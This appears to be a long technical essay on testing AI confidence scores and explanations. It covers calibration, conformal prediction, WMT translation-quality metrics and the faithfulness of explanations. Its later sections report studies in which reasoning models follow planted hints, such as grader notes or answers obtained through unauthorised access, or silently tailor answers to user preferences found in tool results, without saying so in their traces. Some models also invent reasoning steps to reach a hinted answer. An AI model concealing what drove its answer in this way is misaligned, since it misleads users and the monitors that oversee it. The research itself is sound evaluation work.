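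No setting avoids both problems. A team can at least choose the bins before it looks at the results, publish the number of answers in each bin, and also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. Comparing two ECE figures from tests with different bins or very different sample sizes isn't very useful.

### Recalibration

Score B's errors follow a consistent pattern, so a team can correct the scores without changing the model. The team first collects outputs that weren't used to build the score and has people judge which are right. It then uses part of this data to fit a function that converts the old scores into new ones, and checks the new scores on the rest.

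Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), fits a single number. A classifier computes a raw value for each option before converting these values into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw values by the same number $T$ first. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities towards one another, which makes the model less sure, and a $T$ below 1 does the opposite. The team picks the $T$ that gives the outcomes in the fitting data the highest probability. When all it has is a finished score $p$, it can do the same with the log-odds:

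$$z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

For Score B the best $T$ is about 2.1, which turns 0.99 into 0.89 and 0.80 into 0.66. This helps, but 0.66 is still far above the true rate of 44%. No temperature can fix this, because dividing the logit by a positive number never moves a score from above 0.5 to below it. The method suits a model whose scores are too extreme at both ends, but B's scores are too high throughout.

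Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the answers by score and replaces each score with the fraction of answers at that score that were right. If a higher score has a lower fraction than the one below it, the method merges the two groups and uses their combined fraction, repeating until the fractions never fall as the score rises. Score B needs no merging, so 0.99 becomes 0.96 and 0.80 becomes 0.44.

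| | Score A | Score B | B after temperature scaling | B after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.195 | 0.14 | 0 |
| ROC area | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.142 |
| Errors when answering half | 30% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Recalibration removed B's penalty and left its credit unchanged. No similar adjustment can improve A, because it is already calibrated and has no information to recover. So I would look at discrimination first when choosing between scores, and fix the numbers afterwards.

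The last column makes the method look better than it is, however, because the method was fitted and tested on the same 100 answers. With 22 right out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 58%. Isotonic regression will fit this chance variation closely, and with few examples temperature scaling may do better simply because it fits only one parameter.

The data should also come from the product's own task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, ran the same models on two tests and recorded a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. One test required reading values off charts, and the other required linking facts across several financial documents. On the charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average confidence of 97.9 and was right 97.1% of the time. On the documents, its average confidence was 98.5, but it was right 82.9%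 of the time. A team that had checked this model only on charts would have concluded that its confidence scores needed no correction.

The chart results for Anthropic's Fable 5 would have misled the team in a different way. The model was right 97.1% of the time with an average confidence of 89.3, so a correction fitted to those results would have raised its scores. But when Sánchez added irrelevant files to the document folder, the answers Fable 5 gave with a confidence of 90 or more had an average confidence of 93.5 and were right 88.9% of the time. Those scores were already too high, so raising them would have made them less accurate.

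The document test also shows the limit of recalibration. With only the relevant files in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90. Recalibration would change nearly all of these scores to about 83%, which would reproduce Score A.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction shows a set of answers instead of a number. For example, a plant identification app might be meant to list the right plant at least 90% of the time. The team takes 99 labelled photos that were not used to train the model and gives each a score for how badly the true plant fitted, such as one minus the model's probability for that plant. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. (In general, with $n$ photos, the cut-off is the score at position $(n+1)\times 0.9$, rounded up.) For a new photo, the app lists every plant whose score is no higher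 than the cut-off. The list might contain one name for a clear photo and six for a blurred one.

The list is guaranteed to contain the right plant at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, and doesn't need a large sample. It requires only that the new photo and the 99 old ones be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order.

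That is an unusually strong result for so little data, but it covers only the average over all photos. If nine photos in ten show common plants, the list could be right for 94% of those and only half of the rare ones, and the average would still be about 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply to short lists taken alone. If half the photos produce long lists that always include the right plant and the other half produce a single name, those single names could be right just 80% of the time, even though they look the most certain. With a poor model, the guarantee can still hold, but the lists will be too long to be useful. And if the team calibrated in June and users start sending photos in winter, the condition is no longer met and the guarantee no longer applies.

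A team can ease the first problem by computing a separate cut-off for each group it cares about, if it has enough labelled examples of each. The method suits products with a fixed list of possible answers. A chatbot has no such list, so the team would first have to decide what a "set" of free-text answers means and when it counts as containing the right one.

### How well calibrated current models are

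Language models are often overconfident, but the size of the problem varies so much between tasks that an average is of little use. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, using an analysis plan registered in advance. Across all tasks, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were clearly overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, but almost all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

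Psychologists have long known the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so when a task gets harder, accuracy drops more than confidence does.

Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. This let the researchers vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. The models also gave the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers could compare these probabilities with official US life tables. For the one-year margin, the average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

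The models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test than the ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. Their guesses were only slightly more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%, with a best possible score of 56.8%), so on this task calibration had improved almost independently of accuracy.

Because of the hard-easy effect, a correction fitted to a product's usual mix of questions will leave the confidence score too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if it is right on average. A team should therefore check the corrected score separately on its hardest questions, which are often where users most need it.

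The best recent results come from short multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of a particular word in a book, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, came last with 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

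ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is thinner than it sounds. The most accurate model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was right on 82.7% of questions, and it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy and discrimination, so it cannot show on its own which model is better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was in fact underconfident on all four kinds of question. What the result does establish is that the leading models can separate what they know from what they don't. A model with 82.7% accuracy and the same confidence on every question could not have scored better than about 0.143.

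Calibration is worse on harder tasks, and the measurements are also less certain. Sánchez's figures for GPT-5.6-sol imply overconfidence of about 16 percentage points, but they rest on 41 questions, each asked three times. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "8.4M" where it expected "8.4 million". Across all six models in the study, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a confidence of 80 or more. This fell to about 50% after a provisional correction of the grading, so grading errors explain some of the apparent overconfidence. Errors in the labels distort any calibration test, and strict automatic grading will make a good model look overconfident.

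When the folder held only relevant files, Fable 5 looked well calibrated on its most confident answers, which averaged 94.5 confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. But the 20 answers with confidence in the eighties averaged 86.2 and were right only 65% of the time. A single summary figure would not have shown this difference, although 20 answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The largest gap comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model assigned a probability to each and then worked on them for about three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The average forecast was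 61.7%, but the model settled nine, or 10.3%. Its calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% on every problem.

The forecasts still carried information, with an ROC area of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably have used the forecasts to decide what to try first, while ignoring the percentages. But these figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes, and some of those were linked, since one argument settled two problems and another settled three. The model might also have looked better on problems that someone else had picked, because anyone who searches a large field for problems that seem solvable will collect many where that impression is wrong. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that their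 design leaves forecasts below 50% untested.

All these studies asked the model to state its confidence. The model's internal probabilities are a separate source, and the two agree surprisingly little. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, whose internal probabilities anyone can read. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model had assigned to the chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, which means that one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

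Low agreement between written ratings and internal probabilities doesn't show which is wrong, since internal probabilities can also be badly calibrated. So Zhang and colleagues also compared the written ratings with the correct answers. Models tuned to follow instructions, the kind found in products, had an average calibration error of 0.287, while the untuned versions averaged 0.191. Many of the tuned models rated nearly every answer close to the top of the scale, so their ratings barely distinguished one answer from another.

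Praise, criticism and irrelevant text placed before the question all raised the reported confidence and weakened its link to the internal probability. An instruction to report the internal probability made no significant difference. A team that alters the tone of its system prompt should therefore expect its confidence scores to change and should retest them.

Written ratings can still be useful for choosing between answers. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers drew 16 answers to each question. Simple majority voting was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its confidence rating raised this to 78.3%. They advise checking the ratings on held-out examples from the same task before using them in any decision, and avoiding them for fine distinctions if they cluster at nine and ten. The models in the study are mostly smaller and older than those behind leading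 products. Developers of those products generally don't release the internal probabilities, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap is as wide there.

### How WMT scores quality estimators

Quality estimators for translation get more regular public testing than almost any other signal of this kind, but the yearly WMT results mostly don't show whether a score of 85 can be trusted. In 2025 the organisers ranked score-predicting systems by how well they put translations in order of quality.

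To evaluate scores for whole translation systems, Lavie and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy. This measure compares how clearly the human ratings favour one system over another with how clearly the automatic scores do, and it is higher when the two agree more closely. For individual segments, they checked whether the estimator ranked pairs of translations of the same source text in the same order as the annotator, allowing for ties. They counted two of an estimator's scores as equal if the difference fell within a tolerance, which they chose to suit each estimator best.

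GPT-4.1, when just asked to rate the translations, scored highest on whole systems (0.849) but only 0.489 on segments. The quality estimator GEMBA-v2 scored 0.533 on segments. For comparison, the organisers included a model that received only the translation, not the source text, so it could not check whether the meaning was right. It scored 0.494 on segments. Much of what these estimators get right on segments may therefore be fluency, which users can often judge for themselves.

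Ranking measures depend only on the order of the scores, not their values. In 2025, one team converted the raw scores of COMET-22, an established metric, into values based on rank, and both versions scored 0.539 on segments. A correlation coefficient is only a little stricter. If an estimator's scores are always 20 points above the annotators' ratings, the correlation is 1, yet a product that shows green above 85 would approve translations that people rate at 66.

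The segment test also differs from how customers use the scores. It compares several translations of one sentence, whereas a customer normally has one translation of each sentence and wants to know which sentences to worry about. An estimator could be good at ranking translations of the same sentence but poor at picking out the sentences that need attention, for instance if it gave high scores to every translation of a simple sentence.

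For its 2026 contest, WMT again ranked predicted scores by their correlation with human ratings. The new task of picking out error-free segments comes closer to a product decision, and WMT chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to score it:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ is the number of segments passed as error-free that were error-free, and $FP$ is the number passed that contained an error. $TN$ is the number held back that contained an error, and $FN$ is the number held back that were error-free. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose 20 segments in 100 are error-free, and an estimator passes 15, of which ten are error-free. It has made the right call on 85 segments, only five more than if it had held back all 100. Its MCC is about 0.49. The customer would care most that five of the 15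 segments that went out unchecked contained an error. WMT ranks entrants by MCC alone, but the organisers also planned to report precision, the share of passed segments that are error-free.

Entrants that predicted scores had to supply their own cut-off for this task. A shared cut-off would not work because of how error highlights are converted into scores. WMT subtracts 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A major error by definition confuses or misrepresents the meaning, but an ordinary segment with one major error still gets 90, which is above the 85 that the annotators' own ratings had to reach.

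The highlights have their own measure, which changed in 2026. The scorer pairs each highlighted stretch with at most one stretch that a human marked, and calculates how much of each the other covers. It then averages these shares over all the highlights to get precision and over all the human marks to get recall, with a minor error counting a quarter as much as a major one. Suppose an annotator marks "Spanish" as a major error and the system highlights "Spanish!" as major. Seven of the eight highlighted characters match, so precision is 0.875 and recall is 1. Precision falls to 0.70 if the system also highlights a word the annotator didn't mark as a minor error, and to 0.44 if it highlights that word as a major one. This is a sensible way to count false alarms, but it measures agreement with an annotator and doesn't give the chance that a given highlight is right.

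A cut-off can also become outdated. In 2026 the annotators saw three translations side by side, which they had not done in earlier years, so their ratings might have shifted. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes one of the entries, explains that a cut-off tuned on the 2025 ratings might no longer be the best one. The developers gave up some performance on the old data and looked for settings where a small change in the cut-off barely affected the MCC.

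A company faces the same problem whenever it changes its translators, guidelines or subject matter, but unlike the contestants, it can label its own segments. It can have translators check a sample from each score band, count how many segments needed no correction, and fit an isotonic curve to the results. It can then replace a score of 85 with a statement such as "about 70% of segments like this needed no changes".

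## The case for testing the signal itself: explanations

A written explanation is a claim about the model or the evidence, so it can be false, and a team can often check it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that Google's open model Gemma-3-27B made while explaining a script to a user. The model wrote that a function called with 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It may have relied on the parameter names, max and min, instead of following the arithmetic. If so, the mistake should disappear when the parameters have neutral names. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 runs with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names a and b.

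People who favour offline tests want evidence like this before users see an explanation. Getting it takes more thought than testing a confidence score, because the team must first decide what the explanation should be right about.

### What an explanation can be wrong about

An explanation can misdescribe the model. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "Things became complicated", which a machine translated into German as "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert". The verb should be "wurden". Suppose an automatic metric gives this translation 0.8 out of 1. One explanation for the score is that the verb is wrong but the meaning is easy to guess. Another is that "Die Dinge" has eight letters. A translator would accept the explanation about the verb, but if the metric responds to word length,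 the explanation about letters is the faithful one. Readers can't tell which explanation is faithful from the text alone.

An explanation can also be wrong about the input. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Asked to choose the time of day in a photo, the model answered "noon" and cited a clock on the building and shadows from a sun at its peak. The right answer was "afternoon". A blind user can't check the shadows in the photo as a sighted user could.

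Finally, an explanation can be accurate about both the model and the input and still not help anyone spot errors. The explanation "There is a clock on the building" is true whether the model answers "noon" or "afternoon". Explanations can help people spot errors only if those for wrong answers differ noticeably from those for right ones.

Teams confuse these targets partly because their vocabulary overlaps. He et al., for example, call an explanation faithful when it matches the image, but an explanation can describe the image accurately without showing how the model reached its answer.

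### Five tests of faithfulness

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes an early test of the heat maps used to explain image classifiers. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and recomputed the map each time. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change a great deal. Some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced much the same map as before. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the picture, which looks sensible because objects have edges. A method that fails this test is not explaining the trained model, but passing shows only that a method depends on the weights, and its maps could still mark the wrong region.

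In a deletion test, the team removes the features that the explanation names as important and measures how far the output moves. For text classifiers, Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in *ERASER* (2020):

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to its original answer when it reads the whole text $x$, $r$ is the highlighted words alone, and $x\setminus r$ is the text without them. If the highlights are faithful, removing the highlighted words should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only those words should lower it very little.

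Deleting words makes a text unlike those the model was trained on, though, so the output may change simply because the input is strange. Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem for images by retraining the classifier on the damaged pictures, and found that several popular methods picked important pixels no better than chance. But the retrained classifier is not the one in the product. Deletion can also miss redundant causes. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", removing either word may not change the classification, even though the model used both.

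The team can plant a known cause in the training data and check whether the explanation identifies it. For example, it could train a copy of an X-ray model on images in which every pneumonia case has a small mark in one corner. If the copy then diagnoses pneumonia in healthy X-rays when the mark is added, it relies on the mark, and the heat map should highlight that corner. But planted causes tend to be simple, so a method that finds a mark in a corner may still fail to show which feature of a cloudy lung the model responded to.

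An explanation can be tested by changing the input as the explanation implies, as in the Gemma example. This requires neither a planted cause nor access to the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues automated the test. Their software ran a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviour and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. Each investigation cost about one or two dollars. An edit that changes several things at once can mislead, and even an edit that changes only one thing identifies one cause without ruling out others. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treated the measured effect of each edit as fact but assumed many of the written explanations were partly wrong.

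The remaining test is whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour. People who have read a good explanation should predict the model's response to a changed input better than people who haven't. The comparison is essential because people can make good predictions from common sense alone.

Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reader. Given a conversation and a proposed edit, it estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour in question. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with reader models from OpenAI and Google. The descriptions often mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For one tool, a judging model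 found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A team that presented such descriptions to users as reasons would be overstating what they show.

### Planted hints in reasoning traces

Researchers usually test reasoning traces by planting a hint in the prompt. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young repeated the test on 12 open models in *Lie to Me* (2026). The model first answers a multiple-choice question without help, then answers it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If it switches to that option, the tester assumes that the hint caused the switch, and a judge checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The result is the share of switched answers for which the trace acknowledges the hint.

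Both studies used six kinds of hint. One was the opinion of an expert, a Stanford professor in Young's version. Another was a false reminder that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. A third was a visual cue, for which Chen and colleagues put a mark beside the hinted option and Young reordered the options to put it first. The others were an answer key in the question's metadata, a note about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

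Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of switched answers and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Young found a much higher rate of 69.7% across 10,276 switched answers, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. At least some of the increase comes from differences between the tests, because Young also measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, though the hosted model may also have changed.

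The rate of disclosure in the traces also depended on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for the answer from unauthorised access, 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. The two lower rates are a problem for chat products, where users often state their own opinions and refer back to earlier answers.

Many products hide the trace, so users can't see an acknowledgement that appears only there. Young searched for keywords related to each hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A summary of the trace might omit the acknowledgement, so a team that shows summaries should run the hint test on them.

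Young ran each question only once with each hint. A model whose answer varies between runs can choose the hinted option by chance, and the test would then count its trace as unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect. Repeated runs with and without the hint would show how often this happens.

A newer test is closer to how people use AI agents, which read emails and files as they work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, in 5,000 prompts. In one scenario, the model had to comment on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The information was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as an email search. Some versions summarised the preference, while others contained only raw emails,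 notes or browsing history from which the model could infer it. When the answer matched the preference, a judge checked whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

In all 15 open models, including large 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, traces recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool rather than a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A team that tests an agent with hints only in user messages will therefore overestimate how often its traces record the decision.

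Instructions did not reliably fix this. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and say how it shaped the answer. The gap between tool results and user messages in how often tailoring went undisclosed narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, the narrowing was not an improvement, because it happened when undisclosed tailoring became more common with user messages.

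They also tested whether the traces helped to spot tailored answers. GPT-5.6-Luna read the conversations, with or without the trace, and rated how much each answer had been adapted to the user. Its area under the ROC curve was between 0.71 and 0.73 with the trace and at most 0.02 lower without it. When the information came from a tool, the trace made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, did better with the trace in all conditions, but only by 0.02 to 0.03.

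### What a missing hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A trace compresses a large computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. They ran the test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the traces omitted the hint. They then replaced each of these traces with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases, the trace had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

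They also sampled many traces for each question. After 16 attempts, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the professor was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but below 0.5 for the two Llama models. Extra attempts made little difference with the other two kinds of hint. A user sees only one trace, and the chance that it mentions the hint could be much lower than 0.9, even for Gemma. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would be enough to reach 0.9.

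In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree that a trace need not describe every internal step, but they require it to include the critical causes, and a hint that changes the answer is surely one. They also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Its trace derived 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8. Replacing that trace with dots might well change the answer, since the made-up steps lead to it. The dots test would then classify the trace as faithful, although it would mislead anyone who read it. So the test shows that the trace affects the answer, but not that it describes the model's reasons.

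Hints also miss some problems. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The explanation is coherent and the sum is right, so only looking inside the model could reveal that the explanation doesn't match the computation.

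Models can also compute without any readable reasoning. When *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler tokens in place of a trace, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 45.8% to 57.0%. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer. A trace for a hard problem may therefore deserve more trust than one for an easy problem the model could solve without it.

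### The objection that faithfulness has no ground truth

Some researchers doubt that faithfulness can be tested. Nobody has a complete, readable account of how a large model reached an answer, so there is nothing to compare an explanation with. Leiter and colleagues concede that such an account may be impossible, and cite Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who called complete faithfulness "a *unicorn*".

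A team can test an explanation without a complete account of how the model reached its answer. If the answer reliably changes when the team adds a hint to the input, and changes back when the hint is removed, the hint was a cause. An explanation that gives only other reasons has left out something that decided the answer. Like most software tests, this kind of test can reveal errors but can't prove there are none.

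A more worrying problem is that results from planted causes may not carry over to natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that performed 35 percentage points better in tests with planted hints, but only two points better on ordinary benchmark questions. The three tools they tested had also helped investigators find quirks that researchers had trained into models, but didn't help with behaviour that arose naturally. A team can use planted causes to reject bad methods with little effort, but it should check the methods that pass by editing real inputs from its own product.

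Researchers have also started to evaluate these tests themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two approaches, one using traces that experts have labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and the other using tasks where the output can be used to infer which intermediate computations must have taken place. The second seems more promising, because experts can't see the underlying computation when they read a trace.

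### Checking an explanation against the image

It is easier to test whether an explanation is true of the input, because the input is available. He et al. designed two scores for people who cannot see the image a model is describing.

*Visual Fidelity* is the share of an explanation's visual claims that a verifier confirms. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, phrased so that "yes" confirms the claim. The verifier, a vision-language model, then answers each question from the image. If $k$ of the $K$ answers are "yes", the score is $k/K$. The "noon" explanation scored 0.50.

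*Contrastiveness* measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer relative to the alternatives. The software first masks every mention of the possible answers in the explanation, so that "it is noon" cannot count as evidence for noon. It then turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo shows the afternoon", and a separate model estimates the probability that the masked explanation $E'$ implies the statement. With $h_0$ as the statement for the chosen answer and $h_j$ as the statement for each possible answer, including the chosen one,

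$$\text{Contrastiveness}=\frac{P(E'\text{ implies }h_0)}{\sum_j P(E'\text{ implies }h_j)}$$

The probabilities were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning. Dividing the noon probability by the total gives 0.98 / 1.71, or 0.57. The explanation fitted the afternoon nearly as well as noon because it mentioned the clock without giving the time.

The Contrastiveness calculation doesn't use the image, so an explanation that is made up but consistent can score 1. Visual Fidelity is checked against the image, but an explanation can get full marks for true details that are irrelevant to the question. Multiplying the two scores therefore makes some sense, because the product is high only when both scores are high.

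He and colleagues tested the scores on explanations from three models (LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o) on three sets of 500 questions. They measured discrimination as the average score for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, and calibration by treating each score as a probability that the answer was right. These are the averages over all nine combinations of model and question set:

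| Score | Right minus wrong (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense plausibility | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| Informativeness | 0.004 | 0.357 |
| Support for the answer, text only | 0.100 | 0.347 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| Average of the two new scores | 0.112 | 0.197 |
| Product of the two new scores | 0.161 | 0.234 |

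The plausibility row is a good argument for testing. Explanations of wrong answers agreed with common sense almost as well as explanations of right ones, so a team that judged them by how reasonable they sounded would have learned almost nothing about errors. The new scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but a difference of 0.161 on a scale from 0 to 1 is still modest.

A team should also compare such scores with the model's own token probabilities. He and colleagues did this for LLaVA. On A-OKVQA, a set of everyday questions about photos, the probability of the answer's first token had a calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.164 for the product. The product did better on MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects, with an error of 0.144 compared with 0.356 for the token probability.

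The scores failed to separate GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos. Visual Fidelity was only 0.024 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, while Contrastiveness was 0.097 lower and the product of the two was 0.082 lower. He et al. attribute this to the answer key. In one case, GPT-4o correctly identified "downtown Toronto", but the key listed "tall buildings". An expert reviewed 20 of GPT-4o's supposedly wrong answers with a Visual Fidelity above 0.9 and judged 12 of them valid, compared with five of 20 for Qwen and three of 20 for LLaVA.

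This account is plausible and consistent with the older scores failing on the same answers. But the expert inspected only "wrong" answers with high scores, which is where mistakes in the answer key would show up. He and his colleagues did not correct the key and recompute the scores, so it is unclear whether the scores would then separate GPT-4o's right and wrong answers. The other eight answers really were wrong, even though the verifier had confirmed more than 90% of the visual claims in their explanations.

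VizWiz also has no fixed list of options, so GPT-4o generated the alternatives needed to compute Contrastiveness, with the correct answer as input. A product won't have the correct answer, so its developers would have to generate alternatives without it and repeat the test.

### Comparing highlights with human error marks

A team can test whether an explanation points to errors by first asking people to mark the errors, as Fomicheva and colleagues did for translation in their 2021 contest, Eval4NLP. Each system had to predict a sentence's quality and score each word by how much it explained the prediction. The organisers used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each system ranked the marked words above the others in the sentence.

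On Romanian-to-English translations, the winning system, from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, reached 0.95. LIME, a widely used method that removes words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, reached 0.63. The quality scores LIME was explaining had a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings, so the predictions were good even though the explanations mostly missed the errors. LIME may have misdescribed the quality model, or the model may have produced good scores without relying on the words that people marked. The contest could not distinguish between these possibilities because it measured only plausibility.

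The winner's results on German-to-Chinese translations show the opposite pattern. Its highlights reached 0.85, far ahead of every other entry, but its quality scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings. The team had trained the system to find errors, using artificial word labels. The highlights could be very useful to a translator, but it would be odd to present them as the reasons for a score that matched human ratings so poorly.

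The contest also left out every translation that the annotators considered perfect, since these had no marked words. They made up between 10% and 35% of the sentences across the four language pairs. A product has to handle perfect translations too, and these results don't count false highlights on them. Highlights in the translation also can't mark a word that the machine left out, although annotators could mark the untranslated word in the original.

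### When the judge is also a model

Most of these tests use a model to judge the explanations because people are too slow and expensive. The judge can make mistakes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) points out that a model reading a trace can assess whether the trace plausibly supports the answer, but has no access to the computation behind the answer. Asking a judge to rate faithfulness from 1 to 10 therefore measures plausibility. Hint tests are easier to judge because the tester already knows the cause, and the judge only has to check whether the trace acknowledges it.

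Even the share of traces that acknowledge a hint depends on how it is measured. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A keyword search put the share at 74.4%. In the second classifier, a panel of three language models also checked the traces without a keyword, which raised the share to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, put it at 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the classifier with the panel, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%.

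The classifiers disagreed most about the professor's opinion. In 883 of 2,034 cases, the keywords and panel counted the trace as disclosure and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened twice. A trace can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds, and whether that counts as disclosure depends on the definition. A team should write down its definition before choosing a judge, and shouldn't compare its result with a published figure that used a different definition.

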